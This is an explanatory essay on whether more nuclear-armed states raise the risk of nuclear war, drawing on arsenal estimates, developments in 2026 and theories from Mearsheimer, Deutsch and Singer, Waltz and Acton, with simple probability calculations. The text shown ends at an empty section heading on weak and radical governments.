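# How the number of nuclear-armed states affects the risk of war, accident and escalation

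## Who has nuclear weapons, and what it means for risk to grow with their number

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and many officials and analysts think each additional one would make a catastrophe more likely. One such official is Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. He said in an interview for *Trump's war with Iran may be ushering in a new nuclear age* (Martin, Tirone and Doyle, 2026) that more weapons in more countries will not make the world more secure. Some theorists argue instead that nuclear weapons make governments afraid to go to war, so more nuclear-armed states could mean fewer wars.

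The debate is about the number of nuclear-armed parties, meaning states that have nuclear weapons and decide for themselves whether to use them. A state that only hosts another state's weapons does not count. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye have US nuclear bombs on their soil, but the US Air Force keeps custody of them.

### The nine nuclear-armed parties

*World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, puts the world total at about 12,187 warheads in January 2026 (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). In the table, "deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The "military stockpile" adds those in central storage, and the "total inventory" also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

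| State | First nuclear test | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1945 | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 1964 | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 1960 | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 1974 | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | none acknowledged | 0 | 90 | 90 |
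| North Korea | 2006 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| World | | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

All of these figures are estimates, and some are less certain than others. Israel does not publicly acknowledge having nuclear weapons. North Korea may have enough plutonium and enriched uranium for at least 90 warheads, though it has probably assembled fewer. The small deployed figures for China and India are based on indirect evidence. Russia and the United States hold about 83 per cent of the stockpiled warheads and nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 that SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists as on high alert.

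Five states tested a nuclear weapon between 1945 and 1964, after which the pace slowed. Israel probably had its first weapons by the late 1960s, and the United States tacitly accepted this in return for a regional partnership, according to *Friendly Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. India, Pakistan and North Korea followed. South Africa built six bombs, mostly in the 1980s, dismantled them around 1990 and disclosed the programme in 1993. It remains the only state to have built nuclear weapons and then given them up. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus also gave up warheads in the 1990s, but these were Soviet weapons and Moscow had kept the launch codes, so none of the three had been a nuclear-armed state in the full sense.

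There are nine nuclear-armed states, far fewer than people once expected. In March 1963, when there were four, President John F. Kennedy warned that a US president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 if policy failed. Policy then changed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) entered into force in 1970. Its members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them, while its nuclear-armed members promise to pursue disarmament and share civilian nuclear technology. ChinaTalk's *Will everyone get nukes* gives most of the credit for the low number to the US policy of extended deterrence rather than to the treaty. Security & Defence PLuS's *Nuclear umbrella starting to fray* defines this policy as a US promise to defend allies against attack, with American nuclear weapons if necessary. An ally that trusts the promise has less reason to build its own nuclear weapons.

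### Governments that reconsidered in 2026

In 2026 allies had less trust in the US promise of nuclear protection. That year's US National Defense Strategy dropped explicit mention of extended deterrence, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nukes all around* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report from August. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) judges that President Donald Trump's threat to annex Greenland, a territory of NATO member Denmark, further damaged US credibility. The Cipher Brief's *The nuclear umbrella is bent not broken* is less pessimistic, and points out that the new strategy documents do not renounce the guarantee. Recent wars gave states another motive to seek nuclear weapons. Martin and colleagues report that many governments have concluded from Libya, Ukraine and Iran that a state without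 nuclear weapons is vulnerable.

Iran itself came closest to changing its policy. On 12 November 2026 the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the country's Supreme Leader, asked the authorities to study leaving the NPT and to revise the defence doctrine. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) notes that the idea had until then circulated mainly in parliament, where members filed a withdrawal bill in late March, a month after US-Israeli strikes killed the previous Supreme Leader. Some members of parliament want the bomb outright. In mid-November, however, Iran was still in the treaty and its official position was still that it sought no weapon. Gândul's *Iranul ia în calcul dezvoltarea bombei atomice* reports that the leadership had not made a final decision.

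In South Korea, the pressure comes from the public. A record 61.1 per cent of adults in a July 2026 survey backed a South Korean bomb, up from 51.8 per cent a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *Less than 40% of S. Koreans say unification with N. Korea necessary* (2026). The university institute that commissioned the survey warned against reading the answer as a judgement on the costs or the diplomatic pressure that would follow. That limitation is serious because those consequences have held the government back. Sputnik's *民调：逾60%韩国人支持韩国拥有核武器* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, reports 65 per cent support in a later poll but adds that Seoul has repeatedly said it has no plan to build a bomb, citing the threat of sanctions.

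Rao (2026), in *Nuclear proliferation gathers pace globally*, reports that Poland's president called in February for independent nuclear capabilities. Polish officials later held talks instead about a role in NATO's nuclear deterrence, which relies on US weapons, as ABC News' *Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence* (2026) reported in June. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, was reluctant to rule out revising the country's pledge not to possess, make or admit nuclear weapons. Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact with Pakistan in September 2025, and Pakistan's defence minister gave conflicting accounts of whether it covered nuclear weapons.

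France made the largest practical change. On 2 March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron launched "forward deterrence", under which European partners consult and train with France's nuclear forces. He also ordered an increase in the number of French warheads. By November ten countries had joined: the United Kingdom, Germany, Poland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland and Greece. Defence24's *Sweden exercises with French nuclear forces. Who is next?* (2026) describes an exercise that month in which French Rafale and Swedish Gripen aircraft flew together in northern Sweden, without nuclear weapons. Defence24's *France embraces adaptive deterrence* stresses that France alone still decides whether to use its weapons. Forward deterrence therefore creates no new nuclear-armed state, although it may draw France into more disputes.

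None of this was a decision to build a bomb, and CNBC says the same of the developments it reports. Lack of capacity is a weaker barrier than it once was. Martin and colleagues count more than 20 states outside the nine that have the nuclear energy programmes, industry and engineers to start work on a bomb. Kennedy's forecast proved wrong, which is a reason for caution about predicting a cascade, but only a limited one, because the guarantees that helped to prove it wrong are now in doubt.

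### Deterrence, and three ways a weapon could be used

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. Kamran Ghazanfari, an Iranian member of parliament, said in Gândul's report that no nuclear-armed state has used nuclear weapons against another since the Second World War because each fears nuclear retaliation.

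The threat works only if the attacker believes the victim could still carry it out. Suppose a state has 100 warheads, all at a few known airbases. An enemy that could destroy every base in one surprise attack would have little to fear from them. If 20 of the warheads were on submarines the enemy could not find, the enemy would have to expect to lose up to 20 cities or bases. The ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack is called second-strike capability, and it depends on how many warheads would survive rather than on the arsenal's original size. India is building a fleet of missile submarines, and Kristensen and Korda interpret China's apparent deployment of a few warheads as an effort to strengthen the same capability. When two states can each destroy the other even after being hit first, neither can win by striking first. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction.

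Deterrence works on a leader who is weighing costs, and a nuclear weapon could go off in war without such a calculation. Three kinds of use need separate names:

- Deliberate use is nuclear use that a leader chooses with a broadly correct picture of the situation. The US bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, the only use of nuclear weapons in war so far, was deliberate.
- Inadvertent use is nuclear use that a leader orders because of a false alarm, a misreading or a crisis that ran beyond anyone's intention.
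- Unauthorised use is nuclear use without an order from the legitimate authority, for instance by a local commander.

The threat of retaliation mainly deters deliberate use. It can do little to restrain a leader who wrongly believes that enemy missiles are already in the air, and it may add to the danger. A government that doubts its weapons would survive an attack has a reason to prepare to launch them on warning, before the incoming missiles land, which leaves less time to discover that the warning was false. US officials believe that China is moving towards such a posture. Its satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and pass an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes.

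### How a small yearly risk adds up

Arguments about nuclear risk often start from a yearly probability, which can look small enough to ignore. Call it *p*. The chance of getting through one year without a nuclear war is then 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *t* years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*t*. What is left over is the chance of at least one nuclear war in that time:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*

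At 1 per cent a year, this comes to about 40 per cent over 50 years. The formula assumes that *p* stays constant and that each year's outcome is independent of the others. Neither assumption is quite true, because dangerous years come in clusters and the number of nuclear-armed states has changed, but the formula gives the right sense of scale.

| Yearly risk | Chance of at least one nuclear war in 50 years | Chance of 80 years without one |
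|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 92% |
| 1% | 40% | 45% |
| 2% | 64% | 20% |
| 5% | 92% | 2% |

The last column is a check against history. Nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945, a period of about 80 years. That would have been very unlikely if the risk had been 5 per cent a year, about as likely as not at 1 per cent, and very likely at 0.1 per cent. The record is therefore evidence against the highest estimates, but it cannot distinguish a yearly risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent. Over 50 years, the first adds up to a risk of about 40 per cent and the second to about 5 per cent. The record also does not show how much a tenth or eleventh nuclear-armed party would add to the risk. Judging that requires looking at how an extra party could cause a war or an accident.

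### The claim in four premises

People who warn about proliferation tend to run several reasons together. Andrew Facini of the Council on Strategic Risks, whom the CNBC report quotes, said that every new nuclear state multiplies the chances for miscalculation, shortens the time for decisions and may set off regional arms races. Taken apart, the claim that risk grows with the number of nuclear-armed parties has four premises:

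1. Pairs: each new party can fight every existing one, so a tenth would create nine new nuclear pairs, meaning pairs of states that both have nuclear weapons. Each pair carries some yearly probability of war.
2. Accidents: each new arsenal comes with its own warheads, warning sensors and chain of command, and any of these can fail.
3. Leaders: each new party has a leader who could order nuclear use, and who may escalate a crisis because backing down would be costly at home.
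4. Coordination: crises and arms agreements are harder to manage among three or more states able to destroy one another than between two.

The premises are independent, so an objection that defeats one may not affect the others. For example, if nuclear weapons make governments much more cautious, the risk per pair could fall far enough to outweigh the larger number of pairs, but a faulty sensor could still raise a false alarm.

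All four premises concern the number of states, which is easy to confuse with the number of warheads. The two have moved in opposite directions since the mid-1980s. Perry World House's *Extended Nuclear Deterrence* puts the US arsenal's peak at around 30,000 warheads in 1966 and the Soviet peak at around 40,000 in 1986. Chatham House's *Why America may be triggering a new era of nuclear proliferation* (2025) gives a world total of 70,000 in the mid-1980s. That total has since fallen by more than four-fifths, while the number of nuclear-armed states has risen from about seven, including South Africa, to nine. Fewer warheads could make a war less destructive without making it less likely.

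A simple count of nuclear-armed pairs does not measure how hostile they are. India and Pakistan count as one pair, and so do Britain and France. In May 2025, Indian forces attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, before both governments took steps to avoid escalation. In July, Britain and France declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces against an extreme threat to Europe.

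## Counting the pairs that could fight

The argument from pairs starts with a count. Take *n* nuclear-armed states. Each could fight any of the other *n* − 1, which gives *n*(*n* − 1) combinations. That figure includes every pair twice, once from each side, so the number of distinct pairs is half of it:

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

Nine states make 9 × 8 ÷ 2 = 36 pairs. Each new state forms one pair with every existing state, so a tenth would add nine pairs, for a total of 45. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of states, so doubling the number of states makes about four times as many pairs.

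| Nuclear-armed states | Nuclear pairs | Pairs the next state would add |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 (as in 1963) | 6 | 4 |
| 9 (today) | 36 | 9 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 15 (the bottom of Kennedy's range) | 105 | 15 |
| 25 (the top of Kennedy's range) | 300 | 25 |

States can go to war before they build nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan fought three wars before either had tested one. A tenth nuclear-armed state could already have fought any of the other nine before it built its bomb, but only one side would have had nuclear weapons. Once it has the bomb, both sides have them in all nine pairs. The formula therefore counts the possible conflicts in which both sides could use nuclear weapons. Estimating the overall risk also requires the risk per pair.

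Suppose, for illustration, that every nuclear pair has a 0.02 per cent chance of nuclear war in any year. The total is about 0.7 per cent a year with nine states (36 pairs) and about 0.9 per cent with ten (45 pairs). Over 50 years, the chance of at least one nuclear war is 30 per cent with nine states and 36 per cent with ten. This calculation assumes that the tenth state's arrival doesn't change the risk per pair, and theorists disagree about that.

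### Mearsheimer's argument for fewer pairs

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, put the argument from pairs first in a forecast about Europe. In *Back to the Future*, Mearsheimer (1990) asked what would happen if the Cold War ended completely, with Soviet forces out of Eastern Europe, American and British forces out of Germany, and both alliances defunct. He expected Europe to change from a bipolar system, which two major powers dominate, to a multipolar one with three or more, and he expected more crises and a higher risk of war as a result.

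Mearsheimer argued that war is more likely in a multipolar system than in a bipolar one, other things being equal, partly because a multipolar system has more "conflict dyads", or pairs of states that could fight. Two superpowers form one pair. He expected the major powers of the new Europe to be Germany, France, Britain, the Soviet Union and perhaps Italy, and five powers form ten pairs. Smaller states add to the difference, because superpowers demand their allegiance and leave them little room to attack one another, whereas in a multipolar system they can switch patrons and fight on their own account. Mearsheimer also argued that two powers are less likely than several to become badly unequal in strength or to misjudge each other.

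Mearsheimer's two systems would have had the same total number of European states, but different numbers of states that could start a war independently. A simple count of the early nuclear-armed states can mislead in the same way. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France made six pairs, but three were between allies and the other three all had the Soviet Union on one side.

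The spread of nuclear weapons does not leave other things equal, either. In the same article, Mearsheimer called these weapons "a superb deterrent" and recommended that Washington encourage limited proliferation. He thought Europe would be more stable if Germany acquired a secure nuclear force, provided no other state followed. His view of deterrence has changed little. In *War and International Politics*, Mearsheimer (2025) considers war especially unlikely between great powers whose arsenals can partly survive a first strike, although he allows that they could still fight a conventional war or use a few nuclear weapons to gain bargaining advantage. His argument from pairs is therefore about the number of major powers. It supports a warning about a tenth nuclear-armed state only if nuclear weapons do not lower the risk per pair by enough to offset the increase in pairs.

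Mearsheimer acknowledged that his case "stops short of empirical demonstration, and rests chiefly on deduction." He noted that the European state system had been multipolar from its beginnings until 1945, which left nothing to compare it with, and that some older bipolar rivalries, such as Athens and Sparta or Rome and Carthage, had been warlike.

### Divided attention

Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, also reasoned deductively but reached the opposite conclusion, that wars should become rarer and less intense as a system moves from two powers to many. They agreed that the number of pairs rises quickly, but argued that a government has limited attention for the outside world and that each additional state takes some of it away from the others.

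If a government splits its attention evenly, each of the other *n* − 1 states receives a share of 1/(*n* − 1). That is 100 per cent when there are two states, 12.5 per cent when there are nine and 11.1 per cent when there are ten. Deutsch and Singer assumed that a state must give another some minimum share of its attention before its behaviour tends towards armed conflict. They concluded that having more independent actors is likely to stabilise the system, in a passage quoted in a reader's notes on the article, *Deutsch and Singer Multiple Power* (2008).

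*Bipolarity and War*, by Frank Wayman, a political scientist at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, summarises the argument that a government with several rivals to watch is less likely to fall into an escalating arms race with one of them. Deutsch and Singer added that in a world of many powers, an enemy on one issue is often an ally on another, so hatreds are less likely to harden than in a world of two camps.

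Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism in international relations, disagreed in an article of the same year. By Wayman's account, Waltz thought that divided attention leads governments to miscalculate and so makes war more likely. He also credited the peace between the superpowers to their second-strike capabilities and their hold over their allies. In 1956, for instance, the United States made Britain and France give up the Suez Canal after they seized it.

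A government preoccupied with one rival may provoke it more often, but it also has more analysts who can tell an exercise from an attack. If it divides its attention among several rivals, it may be less hostile to each but also understand each less well. For nuclear-armed states, the loss of understanding could matter more, because misreading a rival's actions can lead to inadvertent nuclear use.

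The assumption that states divide their attention evenly is a larger problem for the theory. India does not pay equal attention to Pakistan, China, Britain and Israel. If governments watch most closely the states they fear, a new nuclear-armed state on another continent takes very little attention away from the rivalry between India and Pakistan. Deutsch and Singer also counted independent states whether or not they had nuclear weapons, so a state that builds a bomb does not add to their count. It may attract more attention than before, but much of that attention will be hostile.

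Deutsch and Singer did not offer their theory as a reason to spread nuclear weapons. A footnote excludes the effects of radical changes in the quantity or effectiveness of weapons. Their closing passage, quoted in *Deutsch and Singer Multiple Power*, suggests that a shift to multipolarity might give time to find a better basis for world order "if the spread of nuclear weapons could be slowed down or controlled". They expected even multipolar systems to destroy themselves in the long run. *Nuclear Technology, Multipolarity, and International Stability*, an article in *World Politics*, describes a similar caution among arms-control theorists, who generally regarded each additional independent nuclear power as a direct threat to stability, whereas traditional balance-of-power theorists preferred many powers to two.

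### How far the risk per pair would have to fall

When the yearly risks are small, the total risk is roughly the number of pairs multiplied by the average risk per pair. An additional state increases the number of pairs and, if Deutsch and Singer are right, lowers the average risk, so both sides can be right about the effect they describe. The total rises if the number of pairs grows by a larger factor than the average risk falls.

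Going from nine nuclear-armed states to ten raises the number of pairs by a quarter, from 36 to 45. For the total risk across all pairs to stay level, the average risk per pair must fall by one-fifth. In general, when *n* states become *n* + 1, the average must fall to (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) of its earlier value. The required drop was larger when fewer states had nuclear weapons. It was two-thirds when the third state acquired them and 40 per cent when the fifth did.

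Divided attention can produce a drop of one-fifth only if the risk responds strongly enough to it. The table compares three possibilities, where *c* is a constant.

| Risk per pair | Total with nine states | Total with ten states | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at *c* | 36*c* | 45*c* | +25% |
| Falls as *c*/(*n* − 1) | 4.5*c* | 5*c* | +11% |
| Falls as *c*/(*n* − 1)² | 0.563*c* | 0.556*c* | −1% |

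In the middle row, the risk in each pair is proportional to the attention one state gives the other. The total is *cn*/2, which still rises in proportion to the number of states, because each state has the same amount of conflict as before, spread over more opponents. Simple dilution is therefore not enough to support Deutsch and Singer's conclusion.

The bottom row would be reasonable if a war required both governments to concentrate on each other, so that both shares of attention counted. The total is then *cn*/(2(*n* − 1)), which falls by less with each new state and approaches half of *c*. Going from two states to four would cut the total by a third, whereas adding a tenth would cut it by about 1 per cent.

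Deutsch and Singer proposed a minimum share of attention, which could have a far more abrupt effect. Suppose that war required 12 per cent of a government's attention and that every government split its attention evenly among the others. Any two of nine states could then fight, but adding a tenth would rule out war between any of them. Real governments do not behave like this, but the example shows how much the theory depends on the threshold and the even split. No one can measure the true relationship between attention and nuclear war, because nuclear-armed states have never fought one.

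### Most nuclear pairs are not rivals

An average hides large differences between pairs. In *Technology, Doctrine, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, written in about 2018, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, mapped the pairs in which one nuclear-armed state tries to deter the other. Acton placed five of the nine states in two triangles, with China in both. The United States, Russia and China each seek to deter the other two, although deterrence between Russia and China stays in the background while they cooperate. In the Asian triangle, India and China seek to deter each other, as do India and Pakistan.

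China and Pakistan, however, are partners. According to an earlier draft of the essay, Acton's *Technology, Doctrine and the Risk of Nuclear War*, China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium and a nuclear weapon design in 1982. France, Britain and North Korea also have nuclear-armed opponents. Israel had none at the time of writing. Its weapons were insurance against losing its conventional superiority or against another Middle Eastern state acquiring the bomb.

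The triangles contain five rival pairs. If we also count Russia as the main opponent of France and Britain, and the United States as the main opponent of North Korea, the total is eight. That leaves 28 of the 36 nuclear pairs without a serious nuclear rivalry, including Britain and India, France and Israel, and the United States and each of its two nuclear-armed NATO allies. The exact count is debatable, but a few more rivalries would not change the proportion much.

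A new nuclear state can form many pairs but few rivalries. When Israel acquired its first weapons in the late 1960s, it formed five nuclear pairs but, according to Acton, no relationship of nuclear deterrence. Pakistan's tests in 1998 created seven pairs, of which only the one with India was a serious rivalry. That rivalry has since produced repeated military crises. Pakistan's entry therefore looks only slightly more dangerous than Israel's if we count pairs, but much more dangerous if we count rivalries.

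An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters for a tenth state. If each of the eight rival pairs has a yearly risk of nuclear war of 0.1 per cent, and each of the other 28 pairs a risk of 0.001 per cent, the total is about 0.83 per cent a year, nearly all of it from the eight. A newcomer with no rival would add nine pairs and raise the total by about 1 per cent of its value. A newcomer with one rival would raise it by 13 per cent if that rivalry were as dangerous as the existing ones, and by 37 per cent if it were three times as dangerous. The simple formula gives an increase of 25 per cent in all three cases.

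Most new pairs would be harmless, but the argument from pairs still matters because states with a dangerous opponent are the most likely to acquire nuclear weapons, so a typical newcomer would probably bring at least one serious rivalry. Iran faces two bitter enemies that already have nuclear weapons, the United States and Israel, and South Korea faces North Korea. Brazil has little reason to build nuclear weapons because it has good relations with the United States, China and Russia.

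Acton's map fits that expectation, showing about eight rivalries among nine states. If each new nuclear-armed state brings one or two rivalries, however many such states there already are, the total risk rises roughly in proportion to the number of states. The number of pairs grows faster than that.

Harmless pairs can also become dangerous without any new state acquiring nuclear weapons. Acton gives the example of Israel and Pakistan. Pakistan was developing the Shaheen III missile, with a claimed range of 2,750 kilometres, enough to reach Israel from western Pakistan. Israel was reportedly working on a missile with a range of 4,000 kilometres. Each may have had other targets in mind, but in December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter to a fake news story about an Israeli nuclear threat, saying that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The more nuclear-armed states there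 are, the more pairs there are in which something like this can happen.

Acton attributed the recent growth in danger mainly to sharper competition within existing rivalries, and only slightly to the net increase in the number of nuclear-armed states. He also judged that nuclear use was probably less likely on any given day than during the Cold War, although the likelihood was rising. If he is right, changes in how hostile the pairs are have mattered more since 1945 than changes in their number.

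### What studies of great-power systems found

Political scientists have studied whether the number of great powers affects the risk of war, using a historical record longer than that of nuclear weapons. Their results apply only indirectly to nuclear-armed states, because a state can have nuclear weapons without being a major power. Acton points out that eight states developed nuclear weapons during the Cold War while world politics remained bipolar.

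An early statistical study, *International Subsystems* (Haas, 1970), applied factor analysis, which groups variables that rise and fall together, to state systems in Europe, Asia and pre-annexation Hawaii. Multipolarity, the size of the system and the incidence of war fell into the same group. That fits the argument from pairs, but the sample was small, and the association cannot separate the effect of having more powers from the effect of having more states that could fight.

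Wayman got a more informative result by separating two kinds of bipolarity, the concentration of power in two states and the clustering of alliances into two hostile camps. The two do not always occur together. In the Second World War the alliances formed two camps, but several states had great power. By the early 1970s two superpowers still dominated Europe, but the camps had loosened. Using data on wars between 1816 and 1965, Wayman found that wars were smaller when power was concentrated in two states. In the twentieth century, but not the nineteenth, war was also more likely when alliances formed two camps.

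Waltz could thus be partly right, and so could Deutsch and Singer, since Waltz was mainly concerned with the distribution of power and they were mainly concerned with patterns of friendship and hostility. Wayman's model also starts from the proposition that the likelihood of war rises with the number of pairs whose hostility exceeds some critical level, which agrees with Acton's map.

Later reviewers have found the evidence inconclusive. *Assumption Testing* (2023), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reports that the academic literature links multipolarity with more wars, but that these are more likely to be civil wars and small conflicts than wars between great powers. Nearly all historical systems were multipolar, which leaves few others for comparison, and scholars disagree about how to classify even those. Three analyses put the year 1919 in three different categories.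 The review quotes the political scientist Joseph Grieco, who sees almost no empirical or logical grounds for thinking that the number of great powers affects how often wars occur. Its authors want the United States to embrace multipolarity, so they have an interest in finding it harmless, but Mearsheimer had himself made the same complaint about the small number of cases.

They are less fair to his 1990 forecast, which they call highly inaccurate because Europe did not descend into general conflict. Mearsheimer was forecasting what would happen in a Europe without American troops or a working NATO. Both remained, so the forecast was never tested. A newer article, Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, examines 226 years of great-power competition. According to a summary in India's World, he counts nine great-power wars between 1800 and 1945, when the system was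 multipolar, and no direct war between the superpowers from 1945 to 1991. He dates the return of multipolarity to about 2017, with the United States, China and Russia as the great powers, and expects the next 50 years to be more dangerous than the last 50.

Nine wars in 145 years is one every 16 years. At that rate the Cold War would have had about three, and the probability of none would have been only about 6 per cent, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the peace. Having fewer pairs would be enough to explain it. If there were typically five great powers before 1945, they formed ten pairs, and the yearly risk was about 0.6 per cent per pair. A single pair with that risk would have had a 75 per cent chance of avoiding war throughout the Cold War. But nuclear weapons arrived at almost the same time as bipolarity, and fear of them would also be enough to explain the peace, which is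 why the Stimson Center calls them "a giant confounding variable". The present system of three nuclear-armed great powers could eventually help to separate the two explanations, but a decade is too short. Three may also be an unusual number. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* argues from three ancient and medieval cases that systems of three powers are more warlike than those with two or more than three.

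The increase in independent states since 1945 gives a broader test of whether every pair carries the same risk. The United Nations had 51 members when it was founded and now has 193, so the number of pairs has risen more than fourteenfold, from 1,275 to 18,528. Economic historians and political scientists disagree about whether conflict became more frequent over the same period. Harrison and Wolf (2011), in *The Frequency of Wars*, found that militarised conflicts between pairs of states had become more frequent. Gleditsch and Pickering (2014), in *Wars are becoming less frequent*, replied that wars between states had declined. Harrison and Wolf (2014), in *The frequency of wars*, stood by the upward trend and attributed it to the formation of new states and their growing capacity to fight.

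If Gleditsch and Pickering are right about wars, the average risk per pair has fallen by more than 90%. Much of that fall happened because most of the new pairs are small states far from each other, such as Bolivia and Botswana, that have neither the means nor a reason to fight. New nuclear-armed states are less likely to lower the average risk in this way, because a state that has built nuclear weapons has the means to fight and, in most cases, built them because it already had an enemy.

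## The case that more nuclear powers could mean fewer wars

The main argument for tolerating the spread of nuclear weapons is that they make governments much less willing to go to war. Waltz (1981) made the best-known version of this argument in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, concluding that a measured spread was "more to be welcomed than feared".

Waltz defended only a slow spread of nuclear weapons. He preferred it to no spread because some countries would otherwise face ruinous conventional arms races and wars, and to a rapid spread because governments need time to learn how nuclear weapons limit what they can do. In 1981 he counted seven nuclear states, including India and Israel, and expected there to be ten, twelve or eighteen someday. He wanted the United States to drop its blanket opposition to new nuclear programmes, but not to promote them. If several US allies armed themselves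 within a few years because they had all lost faith in Washington, that would be closer to the rapid spread he warned against.

### Fear of unlimited losses

Waltz's first premise is that nuclear weapons make the damage a war could do both enormous and obvious. Governments have often started conventional wars hoping to win with few losses. Britain and France drifted into the Crimean War in the 1850s expecting an easy victory, and Japan attacked the United States in 1941 hoping that the Americans would tire of fighting. A leader facing nuclear weapons cannot reason this way, because every warhead that gets through could destroy a city.

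A small chance of nuclear retaliation can be enough to deter an attack. Suppose a government values a piece of territory at 1 and the loss of several cities at 100. If there is a 2 per cent chance of losing those cities to retaliation, the expected loss is 2, twice what the territory is worth. The defender therefore only has to convince the attacker that it might retaliate.

Waltz later defended the argument against Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, in their book *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. The National Interest's review of the book, *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, objects that wars often have no clear attacker to deter. In 1939 Hitler and Britain each wanted the other to back down over Poland, and war came because neither would. Two nuclear-armed governments could also refuse to back down, each counting on the other's fear. The economist Thomas Schelling called such crises contests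 in risk-taking, and they reward the side that seems more willing to let events get out of control.

The numbers above also support this objection. A government that values the territory at 1 and its cities at 100 has reason to accept any risk of nuclear war below 1 per cent if doing so will win the territory. If each crisis carried a 0.5 per cent risk, the chance of at least one nuclear war over a hundred crises would be 39 per cent. Fear of losing cities limits the risk that leaders will take in one crisis, but the total risk also depends on the number of crises.

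The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 fits both views. Waltz cited it as proof that nuclear weapons make leaders extremely cautious, and the two governments did reach a settlement. But according to The National Interest, US officials knew from the start that it could lead to general war. They would probably have invaded Cuba without a settlement, even though they believed some of the Soviet missiles there would be ready to fire by then. That is a larger risk than Waltz's premise suggests leaders would take.

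Waltz also thought that a nuclear war would probably stop early, because a few warheads would sober everyone involved. By contrast, according to the review, President Dwight Eisenhower privately believed that once a nuclear exchange with the Soviet Union began, the United States could not stop until it had finished off the enemy.

### Whether a small arsenal is enough

Waltz's second premise is that even a poor state can build an adequate deterrent. In the 1960s the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, defined unacceptable damage to the Soviet Union as the loss of at least a fifth of its population and half of its industry. Waltz thought this absurdly high. More than a quarter of Egypt's people lived in four cities and more than a quarter of Syria's in three, and he doubted that any government would risk losing even a fraction of those people.

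He also thought small arsenals would be hard to destroy, because warheads are light and easy to hide. An attacker would have to know how many warheads there were, where each one was, and that none would move or be fired before the strike arrived. During the Cuban crisis, the US Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles on the island but would not guarantee the rest.

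Critics worry that new arsenals would be vulnerable enough to tempt a rival into a pre-emptive strike, an attack on weapons the rival thinks are about to be used. The table shows the chance that such an attack destroys the entire arsenal, assuming each warhead has the same independent chance of being destroyed.

| Warheads in the arsenal | Chance of destroying all, at 90% for each | Chance of destroying all, at 99% for each |
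|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% |

If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each warhead, an arsenal of ten has roughly a two-in-three chance of keeping at least one, which supports Waltz. At 99 per cent, ten warheads are a poor deterrent. The calculation also favours the defender by assuming that each warhead's survival is independent of the others'. If all ten are at two bases and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each base, the chance of destroying all ten is 81 per cent.

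Waltz suggested that a new nuclear state might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies. An attacker able to hit only ten targets would then have one chance in 184,756 of picking all ten real ones. If it could hit all twenty, the dummies would make no difference. Decoys therefore protect a new nuclear state much better against a poor neighbour than against a great power.

The temptation to strike first is strongest when both sides have vulnerable arsenals. Suppose a state would suffer 100 units of damage if its rival struck first, and 20 if it struck first itself, because a few enemy weapons would survive. It would then do better to strike first if it thought the probability of an attack was above 20 per cent. Its rival can make the same calculation, so each side's fear of attack increases the other's. If both arsenals could survive an attack, a state that struck first might still suffer 95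 units of damage, so it would have to be more than 95 per cent sure that an attack was coming for striking first to make sense.

Hiding and scattering warheads makes them safer from attack but can make them harder to control. Waltz thought this was a problem mainly for large arsenals, whereas Sagan doubts that new nuclear states will have adequate controls. Waltz's best evidence is that every nuclear state began with crude forces, and no rival launched a disarming strike during that period. Nine states, including South Africa, have gone through such a period since the United States first built the bomb. If each had faced a 20 per cent chance of a disarming strike, the chance that all nine would avoid one would have been only 13 per cent. At 5 per cent, it would have been 63 per cent, so the record is compatible with a risk that would still be serious for a tenth state.

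### Weak and radical governments

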